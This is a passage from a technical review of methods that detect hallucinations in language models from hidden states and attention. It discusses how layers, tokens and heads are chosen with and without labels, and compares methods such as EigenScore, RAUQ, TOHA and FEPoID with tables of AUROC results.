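- Inconsistent continuation. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, the model began with "No", then described both as American and ended by concluding "yes".
- Semantic drift. Asked when a certain novelist was born, it gave a date and then began listing her books.
- Degenerate repetition. Asked in which corner of Missouri a radio station is, it replied "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated this in longer sentences.

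The next table gives the AUROC averaged over five question-answering datasets, with the last generated token and with truncation. For the probes, Wang and colleagues chose the layer with their own label-free rule.

| Method | Llama, last token | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, last token | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
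| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

Truncation helps EigenScore far more on Llama, which often keeps writing after it has answered, than on Mistral, which usually stops soon after its first sentence. On Mistral, EigenScore fell with truncation from 0.751 to 0.735 on SQuAD and did not change on CoQA. Its average rose mainly because of HotpotQA, where it went from 0.659 to 0.736. The Mistral probes improved on all five datasets.

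Part of the effect could come from the labels. A judge who reads the whole reply to the question about the directors sees both "no" and "yes", while one who reads only the first sentence sees only "no". If the researcher truncates the answers without regrading them, the score is computed on different text from what the judge graded. Regrading the shortened answers would change the task as well as the score.

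### The length limit as a setting

Wang and colleagues capped answers at 30 tokens, which cut off the reply about the radio station midway through its third sentence, at "the Ozark Mountains of". EigenScore would use the hidden state for the last generated token, "of". If the reply had stopped five words earlier, EigenScore would have used the hidden state for "located". Neither word gives the station's location, and a different limit would have produced different vectors and a different AUROC from the same formula.

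If a model does not stop by itself, "the last generated token" is whichever token it produces when it reaches the token limit. Researchers tend to report this limit as a detail of data preparation, and it varies between papers. Fujikawa and Sato used 100 tokens for short answers and also stopped at the first blank line. On LongFact, they trimmed replies that hit the limit back to the last complete sentence, which is another way to avoid the problem. Two studies could therefore both report computing EigenScore on the last token at the middle layer and still measure different things.

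Cutting the reply after its first sentence mostly removes this dependence. In the radio station reply, the token read is then the period after "The Ozark Mountains" under any limit long enough to include it. The limit matters only when it cuts off the first sentence.

### Did labeled results produce the truncation rule?

Wang and colleagues compared two positions, the last token and the end of the first sentence, by their AUROC on the test sets. Choosing a position on test data has little effect on the result here. With at least 7,405 answers per test, keeping the better of two scores that are no better than chance would add less than 0.01 to the AUROC, and EigenScore gained more than twenty times that on Llama.

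Labels also entered earlier, through one of the two reasons Wang and colleagues give for the rule. That reason is Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is at the exact answer, which they obtained from probes trained on labeled answers. The other reason is that models tend to answer early, which anyone can see by reading a few outputs.

A more serious question is whether the rule suits other tasks. The prompts in these tests include an instruction to answer as briefly as possible, so the answer comes first. Mrykhin and Malykh gave their models grade-school math problems and told them to work step by step and write the final answer at the end. The first sentence of such a reply ends before the model reaches an answer, so the rule would use a hidden state that could not yet reflect the result. In a reply of several paragraphs, the first sentence covers only a fraction of the claims.

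A user can decide whether the rule fits from the format of the outputs, without labels. For short factual questions, the rule is the best-supported label-free way to choose the token for EigenScore, based on evidence from two models and five datasets.

### The whole prompt and the answer

Sriramanan and colleagues compute the Hidden Score and Attention Score over the prompt and answer together. A token's internal states depend only on itself and earlier tokens, so for a given prompt, the prompt tokens have the same states whether the answer is correct or hallucinated. Only the answer tokens' states differ, and the scores average that difference over the prompt tokens as well.

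Suppose the average log self-attention over a 20-token answer is 0.43 higher when the answer is false, as it was over the title in the dinosaur example. With a 300-token prompt, the difference in the Attention Score shrinks to 0.43 × 20/320, or 0.027. The shrinking alone would not change the AUROC if every answer had the same prompt, but in a real test the prompts differ, and those differences easily hide a gap of 0.027.

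The Hidden Score works differently but has the same weakness. The log-determinant for the joined text equals the prompt's own log-determinant plus a term for the volume that the answer's hidden states add at right angles to the prompt's. The first term doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Computing the score on the answer alone would remove that term, but it would also change what the score measures, because it would no longer compare the answer's vectors with the prompt's.

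One test by Sriramanan and colleagues fits this account. They used 500 texts from the FAVA training set, in which a GPT model inserted errors into correct passages. The prompts contain several reference documents. With Llama-2-7B, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.514 and the Attention Score 0.696. Perplexity and the entropy score described below, which both use only the answer's tokens, had 0.742 and 0.744. Sriramanan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that inserting errors artificially disturbs the probabilities of the text. Computing the Attention Score over the answer alone would show which explanation is right, without new labels.

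### Sliding windows

Entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. Sriramanan and colleagues compute it from the 50 most likely tokens at each position of the answer and average over positions. Their windowed version averages over short overlapping stretches and keeps the highest average.

Averaging entropy over a whole answer dilutes a short error in proportion to the answer's length, and taking the maximum over short windows avoids this. For example, if a 100-token answer has an entropy of 1 everywhere except in a false name of five tokens, where it is 3, the average is 1.10, compared with 1.00 for an answer without the error. The highest average over any five-token window is 3, compared with 1.

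The maximum tends to rise with the number of windows, just as the best result from many layers tends to rise with the number of layers tried. If the entropy of each token in an error-free text varied at random around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest average among 20 separate five-token windows would typically be about 1.4. In a text of 1,000 tokens, which has 200 such windows, it would typically be about 1.6. Longer texts therefore tend to score higher even when they contain no errors.

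The next table compares the two versions. The rows for single error types are from FAVA-Annotation with Llama-2-7B.

| Test | Average over the answer | Highest window |
|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation, Llama-2-7B | 0.538 | 0.569 |
| FAVA-Annotation, Vicuna-7B | 0.523 | 0.552 |
| FAVA training set, Llama-2-7B | 0.744 | 0.770 |
| FAVA training set, Llama-3-8B | 0.792 | 0.784 |
| Entity errors | 0.459 | 0.574 |
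| Invented content | 0.441 | 0.623 |
| Relation errors | 0.558 | 0.526 |
| Subjective content | 0.612 | 0.548 |
| Unverifiable content | 0.602 | 0.550 |

(The entropy results that the paper prints for Llama-3-8B on FAVA-Annotation match Llama-2's to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

The window adds about 0.03 in three of the four overall tests and loses 0.01 in the other. A useless score varies by about 0.03 on 334 passages, but the comparison is steadier than that because both versions were run on the same passages. The results by error type are more informative. Windows help with wrong names, as the dilution argument predicts, and hurt with subjective or unverifiable content, which may run through a whole passage. They do not help with relation errors, which are often a single wrong word, but that test has only 50 passages.

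On entity errors and invented content, the plain average scores below 0.5. Passages with these errors have slightly lower average entropy than correct ones but a higher peak, so using the window reverses the direction of the score. A user who switched from one version to the other would have to choose the direction again.

The window's length is another free choice. The paper gives the number of tokens used to compute the entropy, 50, but not the window length. The best length would depend on where in a false span the signal lies. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) studies this by grouping hallucinated tokens by their position in the span and measuring how well entropy, perplexity and similar signals separate each group from correct tokens. If the first token stands out most, as the title suggests, even a five-token window dilutes its signal.

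Scoring token by token also makes a sample look larger than it is. Tokens in the same answer share a prompt and a context, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of prompts than to the number of tokens. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) tested geometric statistics of hidden states in GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 15 prompts per group. Treating each token as a separate observation made two statistics based on angles look significant. When the analysis used one value per prompt, they reached significance in at most 3 of 20 runs. The paper estimates the inflation at 4 to 16 times.

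### Varying the layer and the token together

If the best layer depends on the token, users have to search over both together, and a default for one is of little use without a default for the other. All the studies that vary both use trained detectors.

In the tests by Fujikawa and Sato, the best layer was the same for the last token, the average and the maximum on all four short-answer datasets, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The best layers differed on Llama-3.3-70B, where the average did best at layer 76 on TriviaQA and the last token at layer 36, but performance there changes little from layer to layer near the peaks. These results suggest that, for models of ordinary size, one can choose the layer first and the token afterwards.

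Mrykhin and Malykh compared two positions that are farther apart, the end of the question and the second-to-last token of the whole text. In their two smaller Qwen3 models, the median best layer was the same for both positions. In the largest, it was four layers later for the second-to-last token. The best layer was the same for both positions on trivia questions, but on medical questions it was six layers earlier for the end of the question. This may be because the medical answers are single letters, and the second-to-last token is right next to the answer.

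The choices of layer and token also seem to interact. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the layer curves of Llama and Mistral looked more alike after truncation. Some of the apparent difference between the models' best layers may therefore come from where their answers stop.

By contrast, *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls the layer, not the token, "the more consequential choice". Its detector joins the hidden states of each token and the one before it. But it classifies every token in a text, so the task fixes the position, and the only token choice left is whether to add the previous token. When one vector has to represent a whole answer, the choice of token can matter far more, as the effect of truncation on EigenScore shows.

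## Can the layer be chosen without labels?

Choosing the middle layer requires no labels, but the choice doesn't adapt to the model or the data. Some researchers have looked for rules that do. These rules compute a number at every layer from a collection of unlabeled answers and pick the layer where it is highest or lowest. Wang and colleagues published the broadest test of these rules at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They compare three measures from earlier work with a new one of their own.

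### Effective rank, curvature and intrinsic dimension

Effective rank and intrinsic dimension both start from a matrix in which each row is one answer's hidden state at a given layer.

RankMe, a measure of effective rank, estimates how many directions the rows spread along. It divides the matrix's singular values by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and then computes

RankMe = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

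Ten equal singular values give a RankMe of 10. Two singular values of 10 and 1 give 1.36, because the second direction contributes little. The rule picks the layer with the highest RankMe, on the argument that a flat boundary can more easily separate points that spread in many directions.

The curvature rule instead treats the hidden states of successive tokens within each answer as points on a path and averages the angles at which the path turns. For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) turns by 45 degrees. The rule picks the layer with the lowest average, where the paths are straightest. Earlier work found that language models straighten these paths in their intermediate layers, and that straighter paths correlate with better results on other tasks.

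Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where a set of points lies. Points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if the sheet sits in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Wang and colleagues estimate it with a method called TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbor, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the intrinsic dimension is d and the points are spread evenly at small scales, then

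P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d) for any m above 1

Half of the ratios therefore exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 when d is 2 and 1.07 when d is 10. In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbors are almost equally far from it. TwoNN finds the d that best fits all the ratios, and the rule picks the layer with the highest d.

### The first effective peak

The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension is often near the output. Wang and colleagues found that the dimension tends to peak twice, first in the intermediate layers and then, often higher, close to the end. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the return of surface detail as the model prepares to choose the next word. Their evidence for this is weak. On one of the three tasks they used to check it, sorting news articles by topic, probes at the first peak and at the six surrounding layers differed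 by less than 0.001.

Their rule, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), doesn't depend on the explanation. They set its look-ahead, w, to 7 layers for most models.

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer.
2. List the peaks, meaning layers with a higher dimension than the layers just before and after them.
3. Starting from the shallowest peak, look at the next w layers. Discard the peak if the dimension rises at every step from the first of these layers to the last and ends above the peak.
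4. Pick the first peak that survives, or the shallowest if none does.

Here is an invented curve for a model with 20 layers.

| Layers | Intrinsic dimension, layer by layer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 8, 10, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20 |
| 11 to 20 | 21, 19, 18, 17, 16, 18, 20, 23, 25, 22 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 11 and 19. The dimension rises at every layer from 9 at layer 3 to 18 at layer 9, so FEPoID discards the peak at layer 2. After layer 11 the dimension falls for four layers, so FEPoID keeps that peak even though the dimension reaches 23 by layer 18. FEPoID picks layer 11, while the rule that takes the highest dimension picks layer 19.

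A longer look-ahead discards fewer peaks, because it requires a longer unbroken climb. If the dimension at layer 7 were 13 instead of 15, the climb after layer 2 would be broken, and FEPoID with a look-ahead of 7 would pick layer 2. With a look-ahead of 3 it would still pick layer 11. So the look-ahead is another free choice. Wang and colleagues used 3 for their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. They report that the results barely change over a wide range of values, except on TriviaQA with answers cut to their first sentence, where a longer look-ahead did visibly better. They needed labels to find this out, but someone who adopts their value does not need any.

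### How the rules compared

To compare the rules, Wang and colleagues train a probe, a small neural network, on the last token's hidden state at the layer each rule picks. They use 9,000 labeled answers (7,200 for HaluEval, one of the two summarization sets). The table gives the AUROC averaged over five question-answering sets and over the two summarization sets, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

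| Rule for picking the layer | Needs labels | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe, highest | No | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Curvature, lowest | No | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Intrinsic dimension, highest | No | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| FEPoID | No | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Validation loss, lowest | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
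| Relative gradient size, highest | Yes | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Gradient consistency, highest | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

The last three rules need labeled validation answers, 1,000 for most datasets. One uses validation loss, which is the average penalty for the probabilities that a probe assigns to those answers. The other two use the gradient of that loss, which shows how training would change the probe's weights.

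FEPoID has the best average in all four columns. It does better than choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension because it avoids late peaks, and the difference can be large. On TriviaQA with base Llama-3.1-8B, the layer with the highest dimension gave an AUROC of 0.618, and FEPoID's layer gave 0.814.

On question answering, FEPoID does about as well without labels as validation loss does with 1,000 of them. Wang and colleagues tested five models on five question-answering sets, with and without cutting the answers to their first sentence, for 50 comparisons in total. FEPoID did better in 23 and worse in 13. In the other 14, the two results agree to four digits, presumably because both rules picked the same layer. Averaged over the five sets, the two rules' results never differed by more than 0.008.

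On summaries, FEPoID beat validation loss by 0.017 on Llama and 0.060 on Mistral, even though validation loss uses labels. Loss and AUROC measure different things, and a probe that ranks answers well but is overconfident has a high loss and a high AUROC. The comparison does not include the more natural rule, which Fujikawa and Sato used, of picking the layer with the highest AUROC on the validation answers.

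The tables also include no probe at a fixed middle layer, which came within 0.011 of the oracle in Lee and colleagues' test. FEPoID clearly beats the last layer and several other automatic rules, but its gain over this simplest default is unknown. Layer position seems to matter a little in these data, since logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUROC of 0.838 at FEPoID's layer and at most 0.826 at nearby layers.

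Computing the intrinsic dimension at all 32 layers for FEPoID took about 10 seconds per dataset, compared with 30 for validation loss and 45 for curvature. FEPoID needs a collection of answers, and Wang and colleagues used all 10,000 from the training and validation sets. With only a few dozen answers, the intrinsic-dimension curve might be much noisier.

The same idea doesn't help choose a token. Cutting the answers to their first sentence greatly improved the probes on Llama, but the intrinsic dimension at the selected layers hardly changed. The shape of the intrinsic dimension curve across layers may show which layer to use, but its height is a poor guide to how much a hidden state reveals about the answer.

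### Does this work for training-free scores?

FEPoID chooses a layer without labels, but the detector that uses this layer is a supervised probe. Fitting the probe takes 9,000 labels, and Wang and colleagues also used the validation labels to decide which stage of training to keep. Anyone with that many labels could use them to choose the layer too. Choosing the layer without labels would be far more useful for a training-free score, which needs labels only to choose its settings.

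FEPoID has not been tried on any such score. In the same experiments, EigenScore was computed at the middle layer, where its AUROC was well below its oracle AUROC, and the score based on local intrinsic dimension used its own layer-selection rule. Testing FEPoID with EigenScore would only require computing EigenScore at the layers FEPoID had already picked.

The rule for local intrinsic dimension is the closest thing to a test. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed both the score and the rule. TwoNN gives one dimension for a whole set of answers, but their score gives one for each answer. It uses the distances Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_T from the answer's hidden state to its T nearest neighbors among the other answers:

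score = 1 / (the average of log(Q_T/Q_j) over j = 1, …, T − 1)

With three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4, the score is 0.96. With neighbors at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.8, because the distances are nearly equal. Yin and colleagues use 500 neighbors and expect hallucinated answers to score higher.

To pick the layer, they add up the scores of all answers at each layer, find the layer with the highest total and move one layer deeper. The extra step comes from plots for Llama-2-7B on four question-answering sets, where the AUROC curve resembled the curve of these totals but lagged it by one or two layers. A new user can apply the rule without labels, but the idea for the extra step came from labeled test data. With this rule, their best version averaged an AUROC of 0.746 on Llama-2-7B when the prompt contained no worked examples, compared with 0.694 for the strongest competing method.

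The same score was close to chance on the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested. A second peak in the dimension, at a late layer, could explain part of this. The curves for Llama-2-7B each had a single peak, which was a reliable guide for choosing the layer. When the highest peak is near the output, going one layer deeper gives worse results.

But this can't be the reason in every case. For Mistral on SQuAD, FEPoID and the highest intrinsic dimension gave probes the same AUROC, 0.868, so they almost certainly picked the same layer. If Yin and colleagues' estimator peaks there too, their score used the layer right after it and got an AUROC of only 0.569. So an excellent layer for a probe can be a poor one for a training-free score. On average, the score's AUROC is far below its oracle AUROC, so it often does better at other layers, which FEPoID would have no reason to pick. EigenScore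 uses the hidden states differently and might do better with FEPoID, but the probe results are not enough to assume so.

Even when the layer is chosen without labels, we still need to know whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. Fitting a probe determines this, but a fixed score needs either a theory that correctly predicts the direction or some labels to check it.

### Picking heads by where they attend

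The main label-free method for attention maps concerns heads. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) introduced RAUQ, a score that combines attention weights with output probabilities, in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. They noticed that a few heads usually give a lot of weight to the preceding token, and that this weight drops when the model writes something false. When asked what King Henry VIII holds in a portrait, Llama-3.1-8B included a falcon in its answer, though the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In one head of layer 29, the weight fell sharply at "falcon".

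RAUQ works as follows.

1. For each answer, average every head's weight on the preceding token over the answer's tokens. In each layer, keep the head with the highest average.
2. Give the first token a confidence equal to its probability. For every later token, compute confidence = α × probability + (1 − α) × attention weight × confidence of the preceding token.
3. Average the negative logarithms of the confidences to get one uncertainty value per layer.
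4. Report the highest value among the layers in the middle third of the model.

Suppose α is 0.2, the preceding token has a confidence of 0.9, and the current token has a probability of 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.6, the current token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.59. With a weight of 0.1, its confidence is 0.23.

Vazhentsev and colleagues mostly report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves after discarding the most uncertain ones. Random scores get 0 and a perfect score gets 1. To check the head rule, they used 100 labeled examples per task to find the best head in each layer, then kept those heads for all answers. This gave an average ratio of 0.394 over twelve datasets, against 0.395 for the rule without labels. The rule often picks the same head across answers. In layers 12 and 13 of Llama-3.1-8B,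 it picked the same head for every answer on both a translation set and CoQA, but in layer 14, its most frequent choice on CoQA accounted for only 27% of answers.

The choice of layers had a similarly small effect. On six of the datasets, the middle third of layers averaged 0.380 and all layers together averaged 0.377. Layer 22, the best single layer, averaged 0.385, but finding it requires labels. Layer 30 alone averaged 0.320, so using a single badly placed layer does worsen results. RAUQ is probably less sensitive to the layer than other attention scores because the same token probabilities enter the formula at every layer.

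The head rule also improves the Attention Score, which averages over all heads.

| Version of the Attention Score, Llama-3.1-8B | Average ratio, twelve datasets |
|---|---|
| Original, over prompt and answer | 0.069 |
| Answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Answer tokens only, one head picked by the rule | 0.144 |

Leaving out the prompt helped, as expected if prompt tokens dilute the signal, but both changes hurt on some datasets. On SAMSum, a set of dialogues to summarize, the ratio fell from 0.117 to −0.043 when the rule picked the head. On a set of medical questions, the ratio was below zero for all three versions, so the score pointed the wrong way. The expected direction also differs between methods. RAUQ treats a low attention weight as a sign of hallucination, while Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high Attention Score as one.

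RAUQ needs no labels on a new dataset, but Vazhentsev and colleagues used labels to design it. They found the pattern it relies on by comparing the ten best and ten worst answers to TruthfulQA, which is also one of their twelve benchmarks. They set α to 0.2 using a small sample from other data, and use 0.9 for instruction-tuned models. A few constants serve many datasets, so they can't have inflated the results by much.

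### Copying heads in place of labeled ones

TOHA, the attention-based detector, normally picks its heads using 100 labeled answers, but its label-free version always uses the model's top four copying heads. A copying head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. If there is no earlier occurrence, it attends to the first token instead, and Bazarova and colleagues saw this more often in hallucinated answers.

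| Model and dataset | Heads picked with labels | Top four copying heads | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

With Llama, the label-free version loses almost nothing, and the gap on MS MARCO is within the variation between data splits. With Mistral, it loses 0.10 and 0.12, several times that variation. The best competing method in each row needs no labels either, and either samples further answers or uses the entropy of the output probabilities. A user without labels would therefore have done better with another method in three of the four cases, although Bazarova and colleagues call the label-free version "highly competitive".

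The test covers two of the paper's five models and two of its six datasets. The paper gives no reason for using four heads. In Mistral, exactly four heads separated hallucinated from grounded answers on every dataset, and in Llama-2-7B, three did.

### Using every layer at once

Summing a score over all layers avoids choosing one. Du and colleagues tried this with HaloScope, and the sum performed poorly compared with the best single layer.

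| Model and dataset | Best single layer | Sum over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.786 | 0.658 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TyDiQA | 0.940 | 0.876 |
| OPT-6.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.630 |
| OPT-6.7B, TyDiQA | 0.810 | 0.700 |

Summing the scores across layers lowers performance by 0.06 to 0.13. Du and colleagues attribute this to the weak separation between truthful and hallucinated answers in the first and last layers. The scale of the score may also matter. HaloScope's score multiplies a singular value by a squared projection, so doubling the length of every hidden state at a layer multiplies that layer's score by eight. If the scores are summed without rescaling, the layers with the longest hidden states will dominate the sum, even if they separate truthful from hallucinated answers poorly.

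RAUQ's results support this reading. Its uncertainty values are on a similar scale at every layer, and averaging them over the middle third of layers instead of taking the highest value lowered the ratio only from 0.413 to 0.404. Lee and colleagues' probes worked about as well averaged over all layers as at the middle one, and they also share a scale because their outputs are all probabilities. Converting each layer's scores to ranks would remove the difference in scale, but nobody has published a test of whether that would have fixed HaloScope's sum.

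### Picking detectors without labels in outlier detection

Outlier detection, the search for unusual points in a dataset, faced the same problem earlier, because its detectors also compute scores without labels and have settings that change the results a lot. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built 297 candidates from eight kinds of detector and tried seven label-free strategies for picking one on each of 39 datasets. A training-free score computed at 32 layers similarly gives 32 candidates to choose from.

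Three of the strategies were designed for this purpose, and each judges a candidate on its own.

- The first checks whether a classifier can easily separate the points that the candidate scores highest from the rest.
- The second checks how tightly the scores of ordinary points cluster together.
- The third splits the scores into a high group and a low group and measures the gap between them.

None of the three did significantly better than picking a candidate at random. The third failed even though Ma and colleagues split the scores using the true number of outliers, which a user without labels would not know.

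The other four strategies, borrowed from other fields, rely on agreement between candidates. One of them picks the candidate whose scores are, on average, most similar to the others' scores. If the similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.7 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C, the averages are 0.75 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.5 for C, so the strategy picks A. These four beat random picking but did no better than isolation forest, the best kind of detector in the pool, with randomly chosen settings. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the seven "would be practically useful".

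Choosing by agreement is likely to work worse across layers than across detectors. Neighboring layers share most of their information, so the layer that agrees most with the others would tend to be in the middle of the largest block of similar layers, whether or not those layers help detect hallucinations. The assumption that outliers are rare may also fail, since Llama-3.2-3B got 188 of 200 answers wrong on Mittal and Mittal's trivia questions.

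The verdict doesn't apply directly to FEPoID, which uses the geometry of the hidden states, while these strategies mostly use the output scores. But Ma and colleagues' standard still applies, so a selection rule is only worth using if it beats a good fixed default. Knowing which default is good requires labels from somewhere. *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* gets them from earlier datasets, picking detectors by how they performed there.

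## How many labels does the tuning use, and what else could they buy?

No label-free rule for choosing the settings of a training-free score has clearly beaten a good fixed default, so anyone who wants to tune the score will probably label some answers. People usually defend this tuning by saying that it needs few labels and leaves little room for overfitting. This is mostly true for choosing layers but less so for choosing attention heads. In both cases, the same labels could also train a probe.

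### The case for light tuning

Choosing one of 32 layers takes at most 5 bits of information from the labels. If 50 of 100 labeled answers are hallucinated and 50 are correct, there are about 10²⁹ ways to assign the labels, but 32 layers give only 32 rankings of the answers. Few random assignments would therefore match any layer's ranking well, whereas a probe could fit almost any of them. And if neighboring layers perform alike, choosing a layer one or two away from the best lowers performance only slightly.

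Sriramanan and colleagues tested how few labels are enough. They computed the AUROC of their scores at every layer of Llama-2-7B using 5, 20 and 50 pairs of passages, each pair containing one hallucinated and one correct passage. For each sample size, they report "a fair degree of agreement" with the curves from all 167 pairs.

But the small samples came from the same 167 pairs, so some agreement was inevitable. Even for a useless score, the AUROC on 50 of the pairs has a correlation of about 0.55, or √(50/167), with the AUROC on all 167. With five pairs, an AUROC can take only 26 values, so at least two of the 32 layers must tie. The paper doesn't report how well the layer picked from a small sample does on the remaining pairs, which a user would want to know.

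Bazarova and colleagues found, using separate test answers, that about 50 labels are enough to choose TOHA's heads. TOHA also detected hallucinations well when limited to one head, which takes 10 bits to specify instead of 78.

### How well 100 labels separate layers

The AUROC of a useful score also varies by chance from sample to sample. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a common approximation for its standard error in 1982. For a true AUROC of A, with n₁ hallucinated and n₀ correct answers:

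Standard error = √([A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀))

With an AUROC of 0.8, measured on 50 correct and 50 hallucinated answers, the standard error is 0.045. Most gaps between neighboring layers are smaller than that. In Fujikawa and Sato's tests of probes, for example, moving two layers away from the chosen one lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.005.

Comparing two layers is more precise than measuring either one alone, because both score the same answers, so a sample with unusually difficult answers lowers both AUROCs. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their difference is the formula above times √(2(1 − ρ)). The last column of the table assumes ρ = 0.9, which is plausible for neighboring layers.

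| Hallucinated + correct answers | Standard error of one AUROC near 0.8 | Standard error of the difference between two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 0.148 | 0.066 |
| 20 + 20 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 500 + 500 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

With 100 labels, tuning would pick the better of two layers 84% of the time if the true gap between them is 0.02, but only 60% of the time if the gap is 0.005. Picking the wrong layer in the second case loses just 0.005. The average loss from choosing between two layers this way is never more than about 0.003, whatever the true gap.

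Light tuning works much less well when the layers are unrelated and only one is good. Suppose one layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, the other 31 have 0.72, and their errors are independent. With 100 labels, the good layer would score highest only about a third of the time, and tuning would lose about 0.05 AUROC on average. The Hidden Score is far from this case because its curve is flat across layers. The Attention Score, which oscillates between layers, is closer to it, and a search over single heads is probably closer still.

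### A guarantee for a finite list of options

Learning theory gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the layers are related. It starts with error rates.

1. Take one detector, fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on n labeled answers is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²).
2. With H detectors, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most H times as large.
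3. Set that chance to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The same formula holds for AUROC if n is the size of the smaller group, so 100 balanced labels give n = 50. The table uses 100 balanced labels and δ = 0.05.

| What the labels pick | Options | Bound on error rate | Bound on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Layer | 32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Head | 1,024 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
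| Any of the Attention Score settings counted earlier | 12,672 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Ten heads, as in TOHA | about 2⁷⁸ | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The second row means that, with 95% probability, none of the 32 layers has a measured AUROC more than 0.25 above its true one, so this limit holds for whichever layer is picked. It doesn't mean that the picked layer is the best or that any layer is good, and it covers only new answers of the same kind from the same model.

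The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of options, so it grows slowly as the list gets longer. Lowering the AUROC bound to 0.05 would take about 2,600 labels for 32 layers and 4,000 for 1,024 heads. The bound is also pessimistic. With 50 answers of each kind, the best of 32 independent useless layers has a measured AUROC that is on average 0.12 above its true value, about half the bound, and the gap is smaller when the layers are related.

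If each of a probe's 4,097 weights takes 16 bits, the formula bounds the probe's error rate at about 15, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Probes trained on 100 answers can still work, because a penalty on large weights steers them toward simple patterns. The formula doesn't account for this effect because it only counts possible detectors. We therefore need experiments to tell whether 100 labels are more useful for tuning a score or training a probe.

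### The same 100 labels in a probe

Bazarova and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They gave TOHA and a linear probe 100 labeled answers each, using LLaMA-2-13B and five datasets. The table also shows maximum entropy, which uses output probabilities and needs no labels.

| Dataset | Linear probe, 100 labels | TOHA, 100 labels | Maximum entropy, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
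| News summaries | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| CoQA | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

TOHA did best on all five, although its lead on the news summaries is smaller than the variation between data splits. The probe did about as well as maximum entropy throughout, so the 100 labels gave it almost no advantage. The probe may have been weak. The appendix with this comparison doesn't give its layer, its token or its penalty on large weights, and the penalty probably matters a lot with so few labels.

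Sriramanan and colleagues also found that probes did worse than their Attention Score. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B at layers 20 and 30, using part of FAVA-Annotation. Their reported detection rates are consistent with a test set of 112 passages, which would leave 222 for training. The probes' AUROCs were 0.558 and 0.565, about one standard error above chance, compared with 0.723 for the Attention Score. The layer for the Attention Score was chosen using all 334 passages, but this probably raised its AUROC by no more than about 0.03, so it still seems clearly better here. A logistic regression combining their various scores did not appreciably improve on the Attention Score alone.

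Another use of labels is to learn weights for the values that a training-free score computes. Bazarova and colleagues computed TOHA's *d*, the distance between answer and prompt, for every attention head and trained a classifier on all these distances, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

| Model and dataset | TOHA | Classifier on all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.86 |
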